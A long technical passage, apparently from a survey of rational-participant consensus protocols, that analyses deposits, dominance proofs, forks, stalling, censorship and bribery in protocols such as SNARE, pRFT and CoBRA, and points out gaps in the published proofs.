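SNARE's deposits are much smaller than TRAP's. In the main example, 101 validators process blocks worth up to $10 million and face a coalition of 65 (20 Byzantine and 45 rational). A deposit of about $11,500 per validator is enough, roughly $1.2 million in total. This is partly because a fork exposes more cheats, so the reward can be 60 deposits instead of 33. Also, a coalition this large with at most 20 Byzantine members must include many rational ones, each of whom gets only a small share of the gain. If the coalition has 74 members, a three-way fork is possible and the deposit rises to about $48,000.

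It takes three betrayers to stop the coalition of 65. If three betray, each can expect

($690,000 − 2 × $11,500)/3 ≈ $222,333,

while an equal share of the fork is $222,222. The margin is $111, and it depends on two failed betrayers still receiving their shares. If the coalition leaves them out, the other 43 get about $232,600 each, and the deposit must be slightly above $12,000 to make the third betrayal worthwhile. This is a cheap correction, but the proof needs it, because it uses the smaller figure as the most that a loyal member can get.

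SNARE answers the second-equilibrium objection for coalitions of up to 60 members, because they cannot cause a fork. The larger quorum prevents the fork, as it does in pRFT, and baiting plays no part. In a coalition of 61 or 62, one betrayer can stop the fork, so betraying is better than staying loyal whatever the others do, at least within a single round.

The objection stands for coalitions of 63 or more members. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh prove that betrayal is a strict best response once m − 1 others betray, which is the same conditional result as TRAP's, and they do not discuss Srivastava and Gujar's theorem. A lone betrayer in the coalition of 65 gives up $222,000 and gets nothing. The low deposits make the problem worse because losing $11,500 after a successful fork would barely reduce a member's share, whereas TRAP's deposit of $310,000 can exceed it.

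Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh also suggest paying a fixed reward to every valid betrayer, which would remove the need to choose a winner and raise the limit to about 79% of the group. The deposit would then have to exceed about $164,000 for a $10 million block. Stopping a fork would still require the same number of betrayers. To make betrayal worthwhile whatever the others do, the ledger would also have to pay a betrayer who fails to stop the fork, and collect the money from the other members after the fork has succeeded.

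## A protocol designed to make honest play dominant

In TRAP and SNARE, a large coalition fails to fork only if enough of its members betray it, and no member can count on the others to do so. Srivastava and Gujar designed pRFT to work without betrayers. Its quorum is so large that no coalition within the limits can complete a fork, and its honest participants collect the proofs of fraud. Srivastava and Gujar conclude that honest play is a dominant strategy for every rational participant of type 1, the type that gains only from forks.

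### An honest round and a dishonest one

Nine firms are enough to show how the protocol works. The design limit t0 is two, the quorum is n − t0 = 7, and at most four firms may be rational or Byzantine. If everyone is honest, a round has four phases:

1. In the propose phase, the leader broadcasts a block and signs a fingerprint of the block and the round number. The other firms check both and broadcast signed votes, each with a copy of the leader's signature.
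2. In the vote phase, each firm waits for seven votes for the same block. It then broadcasts a signed commit with those votes attached.
3. In the commit phase, each firm waits for seven commits for the same block. It has then reached a tentative decision and broadcasts a reveal message that lists the seven commits.
4. In the reveal phase, each firm searches the lists it receives for double-signers. If it has seven reveal messages and has found at most two double-signers, its decision is final and it broadcasts a final message.

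A firm also finalises the block when it has final messages from more than half of the group, which is five firms here. The leader's proposal has to count as its vote, because otherwise only eight firms would vote and two silent ones could stop the round.

pRFT checks for double-signers before finalizing a tentative decision, which PBFT would treat as final. A participant who finds more than t0 double-signers broadcasts an expose message with the evidence. Everyone who receives this message confiscates the double-signers' deposits and moves on to the next round.

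Now suppose the leader and three other firms cheat, while A, B, C, D and E are honest. The leader sends block X to A, B and C and block Y to D and E, and all four cheaters vote for both blocks. X gets seven votes and Y gets six.

If messages arrive on time, D soon exposes the cheats. A's vote contains the leader's signature on X, so D can prove that the leader signed two proposals. A's commit contains the cheats' votes for X, and D already holds their votes for Y. D therefore has proof against four firms and broadcasts it. The round ends without a block, and the cheats lose their deposits.

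If the network separates the two sides, A, B and C can finalise X with the cheats' votes, while D and E never receive the seventh vote they need. No other split of the honest firms would produce a fork, because two quorums need 14 votes and four firms voting twice and five voting once cast only 13. A coalition of 50 in the group of 101, where the quorum is 76, is also one vote short of two quorums.

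### Changing the leader, and the cost of a round

A firm requests a view change, which ends the round and brings in the next leader, if it times out or has proof that the leader signed two proposals or that more than t0 firms double-signed. The request contains only the phase and the round. If a recipient already has the messages that the sender is waiting for, it forwards them. A firm that collects seven requests passes them on in a commit-view message, and it moves to the next round when it has enough commit-view messages. The stated threshold is more than seven, but two silent firms could then block every view change, so the intended threshold is probably at least seven.

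In Claim 2, Srivastava and Gujar state that Byzantine participants cannot force a view change by themselves when the leader is honest, and that if one honest participant commits to a view change, no other honest participant finalises a block in that round. In the example, D and E time out, but they and the four cheats can supply only six requests, so D and E cannot leave the round in which A finalised X. A sends them the missing votes when the network recovers.

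Srivastava and Gujar estimate that pRFT uses on the order of n³ messages per round, the same as Polygraph. This looks too high for a normal round. In a group of 101, it takes 101 × 100 = 10,100 messages for everyone to broadcast to everyone else, so the votes, commits, reveals and final messages come to about 40,000, whereas n³ is about a million. *SoK: A Taxonomy for Critical Analysis of Consensus Mechanisms in Consortium Blockchain* (Yao, Deek and colleagues, 2021) gives n² for PBFT with a working leader and n³ only when the group has to replace a failed leader. The n³ figure would fit pRFT if participants also forwarded each other's messages.

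Message size matters more. A commit contains 76 votes, and a reveal message lists 76 commits. A reveal message that includes the commits in full contains 5,776 vote signatures, which matches the published estimate that total data grows with n⁴. With 64-byte signatures, a common length, each reveal message is about 370 kilobytes, and each participant sends 37 megabytes of them per round. Srivastava and Gujar suggest that future versions could replace the lists with short cryptographic proofs.

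### The dominance lemma

Lemma 4 states that if rational participants are of type 1, t0 is the largest whole number below n/4, k + t is below n/2 and t is below t0, then

Uᵢ(honest) ≥ Uᵢ(π)

for every rational participant i and every strategy π. The condition on t is slightly stricter than in the rest of the paper, which allows t to equal t0. In a group of 101, the difference is between 24 and 25 Byzantine participants.

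The assumption about types means that only a fork has a higher payoff than normal running, which is worth 0. The limits on t0 and k + t mean that the coalition is always at least one vote short of a fork. The lemma needs honest participants to collect the proofs, because a rational participant may have a reason to hide them. Suppose 26 members of the group of 101 double-sign and send their second signatures only to participant i. If i reports them before the others finalise the block, the round ends without a block and i loses α. The protocol burns the confiscated deposits, so i earns nothing by reporting. If i keeps quiet, the block becomes final and i gets 0.

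pRFT relies on a majority of honest voters for this job, but other parties could do it. Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026), in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, study ledgers on which every validator is rational or Byzantine. They assume that at least one full node, a machine that stores certificates but has no stake and no vote, is honest, though nobody knows which one. Clients send every certificate they see to the full nodes, wait for twice the maximum message delay, and accept a ledger only if no conflicting one turns up. This keeps honest clients consistent whatever the validators do, but it requires a synchronous network, and pRFT does not.

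The proof of Lemma 4 compares honest play, which it values at 0, with each possible deviation:

- If i double-signs and messages arrive on time, there are two possibilities. With at most t0 double-signers, the group still agrees on one block, so i gains nothing. With more, somebody exposes them and i loses its deposit with some probability.
- If i double-signs while the network is split, at most one side reaches a quorum. Either the group finalises one block, which is worth 0 to i, or it finalises none, which costs i α.
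- If i deviates in any other way, the round ends in agreement or a timeout. A type-1 participant gains from neither and has no wish to censor.

No deviation pays more than 0, so the lemma concludes that honest play is dominant.

Theorem 5 builds on Lemma 4, by which all rational participants follow the protocol and only Byzantine ones deviate. By Claim 3, a round with a non-Byzantine leader then ends either in agreement on one block or in a timeout caused by the network. After the global stabilisation time, the timeouts stop and the ledger grows. Srivastava and Gujar conclude that pRFT is "(t, k)-robust" on synchronous and partially synchronous networks. By this they mean that the ledger does not fork and keeps making progress, whereas Abraham and colleagues use the term for a condition on payoffs.

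Theorem 5 uses Lemma 4 only to establish progress, which can require every rational participant to vote. The quorum alone rules out forks within a round.

### Without a deposit

The table shows what the deposit contributes, given that a coalition within the limits cannot complete a fork. It lists participant i's payoff for one round in a group of 101, where α is 1, the leader is honest and messages arrive on time. In the table, a double-signer sends everything the protocol requires plus a second, conflicting signature.

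| What the other 100 do | i follows the protocol | i sends nothing | i double-signs, no deposit | i double-signs, deposit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or −2 |
| 25 are silent | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 or −2 |
| 25 double-sign | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 49 double-sign | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

In these cases, honest play is at least as good as the alternatives even when the deposit is zero, so the inequality in Lemma 4 does not depend on the deposit, which only makes double-signing more costly. In the third row, double-signing is worse even without a deposit because i's second signature brings the number of double-signers to 26, which ends the round.

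pRFT's tolerance for dishonest participants comes from its larger quorum and from the assumption that rational participants want the ledger to keep running. Malkhi and colleagues had already reached the same tolerance limits without any penalty. However, a July 2025 summary of Srivastava's thesis from IIIT Hyderabad calls accountability and penalties crucial for tolerating more dishonest participants.

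The best argument for the deposit is that payoffs in practice never exactly match those in the table. Without a deposit, any positive payment could persuade i to double-sign in the first row. With a deposit that i is certain to lose, the payment must exceed 2. A deposit may also deter the failed attacks that make everyone lose a round.

The reveal phase also gives some protection against a coalition larger than the designer expected, but a shortcut for finalising undoes much of this benefit. With 51 members, the coalition can bring both halves of the 50 honest participants to 25 + 51 = 76 votes. If messages arrive on time, the reveal phase could still prevent the fork, because the two halves would exchange their lists and find the double-signers before finalising. However, a participant also finalises after receiving final messages from more than half of the group, and 51 is more than half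 of 101. The coalition can therefore send final messages for X to one half and for Y to the other before the reveal messages arrive. Any coalition large enough to fork pRFT is also large enough to do this.

The threat of losing the deposit then has to deter the fork, but no fixed deposit can do that if the coalition can double-spend an unlimited amount. One strength of pRFT is therefore that its safety within the limits does not depend on the deposit.

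### Ties, and who pays the penalty

Even with a deposit, following the protocol and sending nothing tie in the first row of the table, since 100 votes are more than enough. Honest play is therefore at best weakly dominant.

Honest play may also tie with double-signing, depending on how one reads the protocol. In the description of the reveal phase, a participant can use any pair of conflicting signatures to burn the culprit's deposit through a transaction in a later block. In the pseudocode, however, participants confiscate deposits only when they receive an expose message, which nobody sends unless there are more than t0 double-signers. The proof of Lemma 4 follows the pseudocode and includes no penalty for t0 or fewer double-signers. On that reading, up to 25 participants in a group of 101 can double-sign in every round without losing their deposits. They cannot cause a fork, but they can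 keep trying until more participants join them or network conditions favor them.

To expose a double-signer, participants must keep and compare the individual votes they receive, as D did in the example with nine firms, as well as the lists in reveal messages. Each list contains commits for a single block from a full quorum. Within the limits, only one block per round can get a full quorum, so complete lists never contradict each other, and searching them alone would never find a double-signer. The proof of Lemma 4 assumes that participants keep these votes, although the published search procedure compares only the lists.

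The usual way to handle ties, in both pRFT and CoBRA, is to assume that a rational participant deviates only for a clear gain. In CoBRA, Avarikioti and colleagues justify this by arguing that working out how to deviate may itself take resources. This is plausible for double-signing, which requires modified software, but less convincing for abstaining, which requires only switching off a machine and saves some electricity. CoBRA deals with running costs separately, by assuming that rewards for participation exceed them, but pRFT's payoffs include no such rewards. A small payment for each vote would break the tie between voting and abstaining, and a fine for each proven double-signature would break the tie between honest signing and double-signing.

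### When the others respond to what a participant does

The proof of Lemma 4 sets the payoff of honest play to 0 whatever the others do. But in the last row of the table, honest play earns −1 because the others have spoiled the round. In such cases, a deviation that earns 0 would beat honest play, but comparing its payoff with 0 would not show this.

A firm can gain by deviating from the protocol within a single round. Suppose that the leader of the nine firms is Byzantine and all the others are honest except possibly i. The leader sends X to five firms, sends Y to i and two others, and votes for both. If i votes for Y, as the protocol requires, X has six votes and Y has four, so neither reaches seven and i loses α. If i instead waits until it sees votes for X and then votes for X, X has seven votes and i gets 0. Firm i has signed only one vote, so it cannot lose its deposit.

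This deviation is harmless and even helps the ledger, so it is no reason to distrust pRFT. But it does mean that honest play is not dominant, because dominance requires honest play to be best against every strategy of the others. This holds even though i cannot know whether its vote will be decisive.

Repetition leads to a larger failure. Take the group of 101 again, with α = 1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose 49 others, some Byzantine and some rational, adopt this plan. They vote normally in the first round, in which somebody other than i is the leader. If i votes in that round, they never vote again. If i abstains, they follow the protocol forever.

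The first round succeeds either way, because there are at least 100 votes. If i is honest, all later rounds have at most 52 votes and fail, so its total payoff is

0 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − ... = −9.

If i abstains in the first round and is honest from then on, its payoff is 0. Honest play is therefore not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, even though the coalition is within pRFT's limits and no deposit is at stake. The plan needs only 26 participants, since 75 votes are too few for a quorum.

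The definition of dominance does not consider whether the other participants' strategies are reasonable. The plan therefore still counts, although its rational members would lose 9 each by carrying out the threat and i has little reason to believe them. Srivastava and Gujar's own condition lets the other rational participants use any strategy. They also cannot exclude strategies that depend on past behaviour, because their objection to TRAP uses one, the grim trigger.

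Dominance is easier to achieve when everyone acts once and at the same time. In the mechanisms that *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) analyses, all agents announce their private information simultaneously, so nobody's announcement can depend on anyone else's. In a ledger, however, participants can respond to each other in every round.

The proof shows only that i cannot do better by deviating if the others behave in such a way that the ledger runs normally as long as i is honest, because only a fork gives i a higher payoff than normal running. Honesty is then a best reply, as in a Nash equilibrium, although the result also covers cases where some of the others misbehave without doing damage. It applies to a one-round game, or to a game in which everyone's moves are fixed in advance, provided that i's honest play would lead to a normal round.

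Srivastava and Gujar can still answer that their main purpose does not require dominance. They criticised TRAP because rational participants might settle on an equilibrium with a fork. If forks are impossible within the limits, no equilibrium of pRFT contains one, whether or not honest play is dominant. The ledger may stall in some equilibria, but type-1 participants have no reason to prefer those.

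### A gap in the view change

That answer requires forks to be impossible both within and across rounds, but the published protocol does not rule them out across rounds. Suppose all nine firms follow the protocol in some round and reach a tentative decision on X. They all send reveal messages, but the network delivers seven of them to A and delays the rest. A finalises X. The other eight time out, request a view change and move on to the next round.

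The next leader, P, proposes a block Y that conflicts with X. The published rules require participants to check only the fingerprint and the leader's signature, and view-change requests do not include X. The other seven can therefore vote for Y, and with P they have eight votes. They finalise Y, but A has already finalised X, so the ledger forks. P has signed only one proposal and one set of votes in each round, so there is no proof of fraud.

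If P is a type-1 participant, it gains α and risks nothing, even though everyone else is honest. So pRFT as written does not make honest play a Nash equilibrium either.

Claim 2 is supposed to rule this out. Its proof adds the number of honest participants who help finalise a block to the number who request a view change, and concludes that there are too few for both. But it treats them as separate groups. In the example, six firms sent A the reveal messages it needed and then requested a view change, so they belong to both groups.

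PBFT's remedy would probably work here too. Each request for a view change would state which block its sender has committed to, and participants would refuse a proposal that conflicts with X unless seven firms declared that they were not committed to X. If seven of the nine firms had committed to X, at least five of them would have to make that declaration falsely. At most four firms are dishonest, so at least one honest firm would have to lie. Srivastava and Gujar may have had something like this in mind, since their proof of Theorem 5 assumes that finalising a block also finalises the blocks before it. But that assumption does not prevent a dishonest leader from ignoring a tentative block. A dishonest participant could also deny its commitment to X, so the penalty would have to cover such denials as well as double-signing.

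Other steps are incomplete but not obviously wrong. The published conference paper is three pages long, contains no proofs and refers readers to a longer preprint. Its introduction says that pRFT works for participants of type 3, although the rest of the paper makes clear that this should be type 1. The preprint only outlines the proof of Claim 3 and omits the rest for lack of space.

The proof of Lemma 4 also applies Claim 3 to a round in which i double-signs, although Claim 3 assumes that only Byzantine participants double-sign. This is easy to fix, because up to t0 double-signers can be treated as Byzantine whatever their motives. The proof covers censorship in a single sentence, which states that type-1 participants will not attempt it.

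The pRFT paper lists as an open question whether a protocol can tolerate between a quarter and a third of the group being Byzantine under the same limit on k + t. pRFT's counting argument does not cover that range, because with t0 = 33 in the group of 101, 35 double-signers could fork the ledger. A protocol for that range would have to rely on deposits or rewards for part of its safety, and therefore assume that the ledger can collect a penalty in time.

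## Stalling, censorship and free-riding

pRFT depends on rational participants wanting the ledger to run. Some of them may not want that, because a competitor may pay validators to stop the ledger, or a customer's rival may pay them to keep a payment out. Others may simply save money by doing less work. None of this requires two conflicting signatures, so the deposit does not deter it.

### Why silence leaves no evidence

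Suppose firm A expects firm Q's vote by noon and has not received it. Q may never have sent the vote, or Q may have sent it at 11:59 and the network is delaying it. A has received the same messages in both cases, so a rule that fines Q at noon for not voting would also fine Q when it voted on time. Waiting longer does not help, because delays before the global stabilisation time (GST) have no limit and no signal marks the GST. *Vigil* describes the resulting dilemma, in which an accusation at any finite time may fall on an honest participant, but a rule that never accuses leaves every silent participant unpunished. Double-signing does not pose this problem, because the two signatures prove the offence however late they arrive.

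Srivastava and Gujar require that a participant who follows the protocol is not penalized, except with negligible probability. Under partial synchrony, this requirement means that abstention also goes unpenalized. A ledger can drop the requirement, as Ethereum does with its inactivity leak, which drains the balances of validators that fail to vote during a long stall, even though some of them may only have had a bad connection.

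### The first impossibility theorem

Type-3 participants gain from stalls as well as from censorship and forks. Under Srivastava and Gujar's Theorem 1, no protocol can guarantee agreement and progress if these participants and the Byzantine ones together make up at least a third but less than half of the group, which is 34 to 50 members in a group of 101.

The proof has three steps:

1. By Claim 1, the quorum must be more than half of the group, so a decision needs at least one vote from the coalition.
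2. If the whole coalition abstains, nobody adds a block, and each rational member gets α in every round instead of 0.
3. Abstention looks like a slow network, so no member loses its deposit.

The second and third steps hold up well, and they do not need a binding agreement. As long as nobody is double-signing, a type-3 participant never does worse in a round by abstaining, because its vote can only help complete a quorum and it prefers that none forms.

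The first step is wrong as it stands. The coalition has fewer than half of the members, so the honest majority may be able to form a quorum without it. With n = 101 and a design limit of 25, Claim 1 allows any quorum from 64 to 76. If 34 members abstain, the 67 honest ones can still form a quorum of 64 to 67. At a quorum of 64, a stall takes 38 abstainers. The proof therefore covers coalitions of 38 to 50 for every admissible quorum, but not coalitions of 34 to 37. If the design limit is 33, only a quorum of 68 is admissible, and 34 abstainers do stop the ledger.

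A smaller quorum makes forks easier, however, and type-3 participants gain from those too:

| Quorum (n = 101) | Silent members needed for a stall | Double-signers needed for a fork |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 | 27 |
| 67 | 35 | 33 |
| 68 | 34 | 35 |
| 76 | 26 | 51 |

A coalition of 34 can fork the ledger if the quorum is 67 or less, and stall it if the quorum is 68 or more. In a group of n, any coalition of c ≥ n/3 members can likewise do one or the other, whatever the quorum. A quorum of q is safe from both attacks only if c ≤ n − q and c < 2q − n, and doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives 3c < n. The proof with three hypothetical worlds extends this result to protocols without a fixed quorum, because any protocol that keeps deciding while a third of the group is silent can be forked by a third of the group.

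The theorem's conclusion may therefore be right even where its proof fails, depending on whether deposits can deter the fork. In the payoff table, a fork is worth a fixed α, so a large enough deposit would deter forking if the ledger could always collect it. With a quorum of 64 and such a deposit, a coalition of 34 could neither stall the ledger nor profit from forking it, and the proof does not rule out this protocol. If the coalition can double-spend without limit, no fixed deposit is enough and the theorem's conclusion holds for every quorum.

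### Censorship by turns

Theorem 2 is the same claim about censorship for type-2 participants, who gain from censorship and forks but lose from a stall. The coalition abstains under honest leaders and leaves the unwanted payment out of the blocks its own members propose. It cannot abstain under every leader, because that would stop the ledger.

With 101 participants, a quorum of 68 and a coalition of 34, each honest leader gets only 67 votes and its round times out, while each coalition leader gets all 101. Over 101 rounds, the ledger grows by 34 blocks, none of which contains the payment. Nobody has signed conflicting messages, and network delays could explain every timeout. With pRFT's quorum of 76, a coalition of 26 is enough to do this, so 25 Byzantine participants need only one rational participant who profits from censorship.

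Srivastava and Gujar say that encrypting transactions until their order is fixed does not prevent this. They do not explain in their proof how a leader would recognise the payment it wants to omit, although the leader could omit every transaction it cannot read.

The payoffs are a bigger problem for the proof. Because blocks keep appearing, the proof treats the entire run as censorship and assigns each rational member a payoff of α in every round. But the payoff formula adds up rounds, and nobody adds a block in the 67 rounds with honest leaders. If those rounds count as stalls, a type-2 participant gets 34α − 67α = −33α over the cycle, ignoring discounting, and does better by being honest. The same is true in any coalition smaller than half the group, since it leads fewer than half of the rounds.

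Which reading is realistic depends on what the members gain and lose. If a member gains g from a censored block and loses d from a lost round, it benefits from the strategy when 34g > 67d, that is, when d is less than about half of g. A validator that receives a large bribe and has little stake in the ledger's speed could easily meet this condition. Theorem 2 also has the same gap as Theorem 1, because a coalition too small to stall an honest leader cannot censor anything this way.

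### Saving on messages

A participant can also damage a ledger without wanting to, as the seven firms did when they cut their forwarding in the Dolev–Strong protocol to save bandwidth.

Clement and colleagues generalise the firms' shortcut to a "lazy" strategy for any group with at most f Byzantine members. A participant who has seen s signatures on a value forwards it to only f + 1 − s others, except in the last round, when it behaves normally. With 101 participants and f = 25, a lazy leader sends 26 messages instead of 100, and a participant who has seen only the leader's signature sends 25 instead of 99.

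Clement and colleagues prove that following the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium when the group has more than f + 2 members. If everyone is lazy and f is above 1, the Byzantine members can break agreement in every broadcast, and nobody earns anything. Clement and colleagues also give a modified protocol, and following it is an equilibrium for participants who judge each strategy by its worst case.

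### Voting without checking

Blockchain validators can also save money by not checking whether a block is valid. *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) models a committee in which each member chooses whether to check a block and whether to vote for it. Both actions cost money. If the block is accepted, the members who voted for it earn a reward. If an invalid block is accepted, every rational member suffers a loss larger than the reward. Byzantine leaders propose invalid blocks, and Byzantine members vote only for those. The network is synchronous.

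Suppose there are 101 members, 25 of them Byzantine, and the quorum is 68. A vote costs 1 cent, a check costs 3 cents, the reward is 10 cents, and an invalid block costs each rational member $2. The model then has at least two bad equilibria.

In the first, nobody checks or votes, so the ledger never grows. A lone vote would cost a cent and achieve nothing.

In the second, all rational members vote without checking. The first leader is Byzantine with probability 25/101, in which case its invalid block is accepted. Each member can expect to lose 49.5 cents to invalid blocks and earn 9 cents from voting, a net loss of 40.5 cents. A member that abstained would expect to lose 49.5 cents. Checking would cost it 3 cents without changing the result, because the others' votes are more than enough to accept the block. Everyone would be better off if enough members checked, but no member can achieve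 that alone.

There is also a good equilibrium, in which the committee accepts valid blocks and rejects invalid ones. The last 42 members on the list vote without checking, and the rational ones among the other 59 check first. An invalid block then gets at most 25 + 42 = 67 votes, one short of the quorum. A checker that skipped the check might supply the missing vote, and this risk keeps it checking. If fewer members voted without checking, no single checker would ever be decisive, and each would be tempted to stop.

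Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists if an invalid block is costly enough, and they give a formula for the threshold. A checker who skips the check does damage only if the leader is Byzantine and none of the 42 blind voters is, since Byzantine members among the 42 already count towards the 25. If Byzantine members are equally likely to hold any position, the chance that none is among the 42 is about one in 11 million. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if an invalid block would cost each rational member about $1.2 million. With seven members, one of them Byzantine, and a quorum of five, 36 cents would be enough, so the good equilibrium is plausible for a small committee but not for a large one.

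Planting deliberate errors and fining members who approve them avoids this difficulty, because a member who votes carelessly then risks a fine whatever the others do.

### Paying validators to take part

The payoffs in Theorems 1 and 2 include no reward for voting. If they did, a participant would give up income by staying silent, even if nobody could prove its silence. A type-3 participant who gains 1 coin from a stalled round but would earn 2 coins from a finished one prefers to vote whenever its vote is decisive. However, Byzantine validators also earn rewards, which they can spend on bribes.

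CoBRA, by Avarikioti and colleagues, distributes transaction fees after each window of n rounds, and only if at least n − f different validators successfully proposed a block in that window. If P validators did so and the fees total F coins, the protocol pays out F × P/n. With 100 validators, f = 33 and fees of 1,000 coins, 80 successful proposers share 800 coins and 67 share 670, but 66 get nothing. Byzantine and rational validators together number at most 66, so every window that pays out includes an honest leader's block.

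Each successful proposer gets 10 coins whether 80 or 67 of them succeed. So above the threshold, a rational validator loses nothing by withholding its vote from an honest leader's block, and any positive bribe will persuade it to do so. Avarikioti and colleagues raise this objection to proposer-only rewards in their later paper, *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*.

Keeping the payment out means blocking all 34 honest leaders, which costs everyone the window's rewards. This can still be cheap for the briber. If the 33 Byzantine validators are silent in those rounds, the other 67 are just enough for a quorum, so one rational validator can block it by abstaining. Abstaining costs that validator 10 coins per window. The Byzantine validators earn 330 coins in a normal window, enough to pay for about 32 windows of censorship. CoBRA guarantees that the briber eventually runs out of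 coins, but a briber who has saved for a long time can keep censoring for a very long time.

### How much a briber can censor

*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* divides each block's fees equally among the q validators whose signatures make up its certificate, so a validator who signs a block that omits a payment loses part of that payment's fee. Up to f of the 3f + 1 validators are Byzantine and the rest are rational.

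Let V be the total fees available for a block, c the fees of the transactions that the adversary wants to keep out, and ρ the share of the q signatures that comes from the adversary's validators. Each rational signer loses c/q by signing the smaller block, and there are (1 − ρ)q of them, so the adversary must pay more than (1 − ρ)c in bribes. Its own validators earn ρ(V − c) from the block. If it also spends B coins of other money, it can afford the bribes only if

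(1 − ρ)c < ρ(V − c) + B,

which simplifies to

c < ρV + B.

An adversary that pays only from the block's rewards can therefore censor a smaller fraction of the fees than its share of the signatures, ρ. With 100 validators, a quorum of 67 and 33 Byzantine signers, ρ is about 49%. If 1,000 coins in fees are available, the adversary can censor transactions carrying 400 coins in fees, because the 34 rational signers lose about 203 coins and the adversary earns about 296. If it censors 500 coins in fees, the rational signers lose about 254 and the adversary earns only about 246, so it has to add about 8 coins of its own.

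Avarikioti and colleagues prove that the bound is tight when the rational signers all hold the same transactions. An adversary with a third of the validators can then exclude almost half the fees from every block.

The bound limits the total value that the adversary can exclude, but it does little to protect one ordinary payment. If that payment carries a fee of 1 coin out of 1,000, the rational signers together lose about half a coin by omitting it, while the adversary earns about 492 coins from the same block. To be sure of inclusion against an adversary that spends nothing beyond those earnings, a payment needs a fee of at least f/(f + 1) of all the other pending fees combined. With f = 33, that is 97%. If the adversary provides only 10 of the 67 signatures, the figure falls to about 18%.

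To keep out a payment whose fee is above the threshold, the adversary has to spend other funds, which eventually run out. If the fee exceeds the threshold by 10 coins at every block and the adversary has 1,000 coins, at most 200 blocks can omit the payment. Saved rewards count as other funds, because enough of them could finance any attack of limited length.

These results assume a synchronous network, blocks of unlimited size and an adversary whose signatures are always included in the certificate. Whether the bound holds if block size is limited is an open question. The adversary can also bribe a rational validator to stall a block completely. The adversary earns nothing from a stalled block, so it cannot fund such attacks from current rewards, but Avarikioti and colleagues give no limit on the delay these attacks can cause.

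### Identifying stallers on a better network

Validators who stay silent lose rewards, but the lost rewards do not show who caused a stall. *STAKESURE* states that no protocol can attribute liveness failures to particular validators, which is correct under partial synchrony. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) concludes that even a blockchain that uses Bitcoin as a timestamping service cannot hold validators accountable for stalls unless they upload entire blocks to Bitcoin. A short fingerprint on Bitcoin proves that a block existed, but not that its author sent it to anyone.

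*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the network assumption instead. Before GST, the network may be asynchronous for at most a fraction x of the periods in every sufficiently long interval. With x = 0 the network is synchronous, and with x = 1 it is partially synchronous. For protocols that also tolerate the classical third of Byzantine participants under partial synchrony, the paper proves that identifying stallers is possible if and only if x is below one half and the adversary controls fewer than half of the participants.

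The protocol is a modified version of Tendermint, a relative of PBFT. Participants continuously broadcast signed records of the messages they have received. If a round makes no progress, each participant uses these records to blame others. In a good round, honest participants never blame each other, so an honest participant cannot be blamed by a majority. If a good round with an honest leader fails, at least a third of the group is blamed by every honest participant.

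The simplest rule would be to convict anyone whom a majority blames in more than half of the rounds. Honest participants are safe because fewer than half of the rounds are bad, but the guilty may escape. Suppose 40% of the rounds are bad, and a coalition of 50 in the group of 101 takes turns staying silent, 34 members in each good round. In the bad rounds, the coalition makes honest participants look guilty. Each member is then blamed in only about 41% of all rounds.

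Lewis-Pye and colleagues therefore compare the lists of blamed participants and discard the rounds whose lists do not overlap enough with those of at least half the rounds. Two good rounds each blame at least 34 of the 50 guilty members, so their lists share at least 18 names. A bad round that blames mostly honest participants has little in common with the good ones, and the rule discards it. In the rounds that remain, at least one guilty member attracts majority blame more than half of the time. A refined version of the rule convicts more of them. These are approximate guarantees for the coalition of 50:

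| Share of bad periods | Members convicted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34 |
| 10% | 31 |
| One third | 18 |
| 40% | 12 |

The method fails at 50%, and no protocol can avoid this. If one set of participants seems silent in half of the periods and another set in the other half, nobody can tell in which half the network was at fault. Likewise, an adversary that controls a majority can blame any honest participant.

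The result applies to coalitions between a third and a half of the group, the same range as Theorems 1 and 2. It also covers censorship by turns, because the protocol treats a transaction left unconfirmed past a deadline as a failure, even if other blocks go through. Participants who abstain can therefore lose their deposits on such a network, and the third step in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer holds.

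The deterrent is still limited. Lewis-Pye and colleagues suggest that an interval of tens of hours would make their assumption plausible, so stalls of a few minutes or hours go unpunished. The protocol also guarantees a number of convictions, but not which members it convicts. If a third of the periods are bad and the coalition includes 25 Byzantine members, all 18 convicted members may be Byzantine, in which case the rational members lose nothing.

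A participant can also send its votes to only some members. In the protocol of Lewis-Pye and colleagues, those members forward them to the rest, so the attack usually fails, but the attacker keeps its deposit and can try again. *Vigil* aims to identify such participants. After each vote, every member broadcasts a signed list of the votes it has received, and a member is accused if more than half of the group reports it as silent.

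A protocol cannot always tell who is at fault when members report silence. If 33 of 100 members say that Q sent them nothing, either Q is lying or all 33 are, and a protocol built to tolerate 33 Byzantine members has to allow for both. *Vigil* proves that no protocol can expose a lone attacker who is silent towards f or fewer honest members, and that its own protocol exposes anyone who is silent towards f + 1 in a synchronous round. In tests with 2% message loss, requiring only f + 1 accusers led to accusations against 91.2% of honest members, compared with 0.002% when a majority was required.

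In a group of 100, Byzantine members can stay below the limit by each being silent towards no more than 33 others, and still force the rest to forward up to about 37,000 votes per round. They can do this indefinitely without any penalty.

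## Network delay and the time needed to punish

Double-signing always leaves proof, unlike silence, but the proof is useful only while there is still a deposit to confiscate. Suppose a validator double-signs on 1 March and asks for its deposit back the same day, and the ledger releases deposits after 21 days. If somebody brings the two conflicting signatures together on 20 March, the validator can still lose its whole deposit. On 23 March the proof is just as valid, but the ledger has already released the deposit. In the condition p × L > G, p is zero for a validator that is sure of leaving in time, so no deposit L is large enough to deter it.

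Chung and Liu-Zhang stress that a penalty takes effect only once a finalised block contains it, so the deadline is stricter than it looks. Before that, the network has to bring the two signatures together.

### Why no withdrawal delay is long enough

Take nine validators in three groups of three, X, Y and Z. The quorum is six, so the ledger keeps running if any one group fails. As with the impossibility proof for six firms, the argument compares three cases:

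1. Z is dead, and X and Y are honest. The ledger must go on without Z. The members of Y later decide to leave, and 21 days after their request they get their deposits back.
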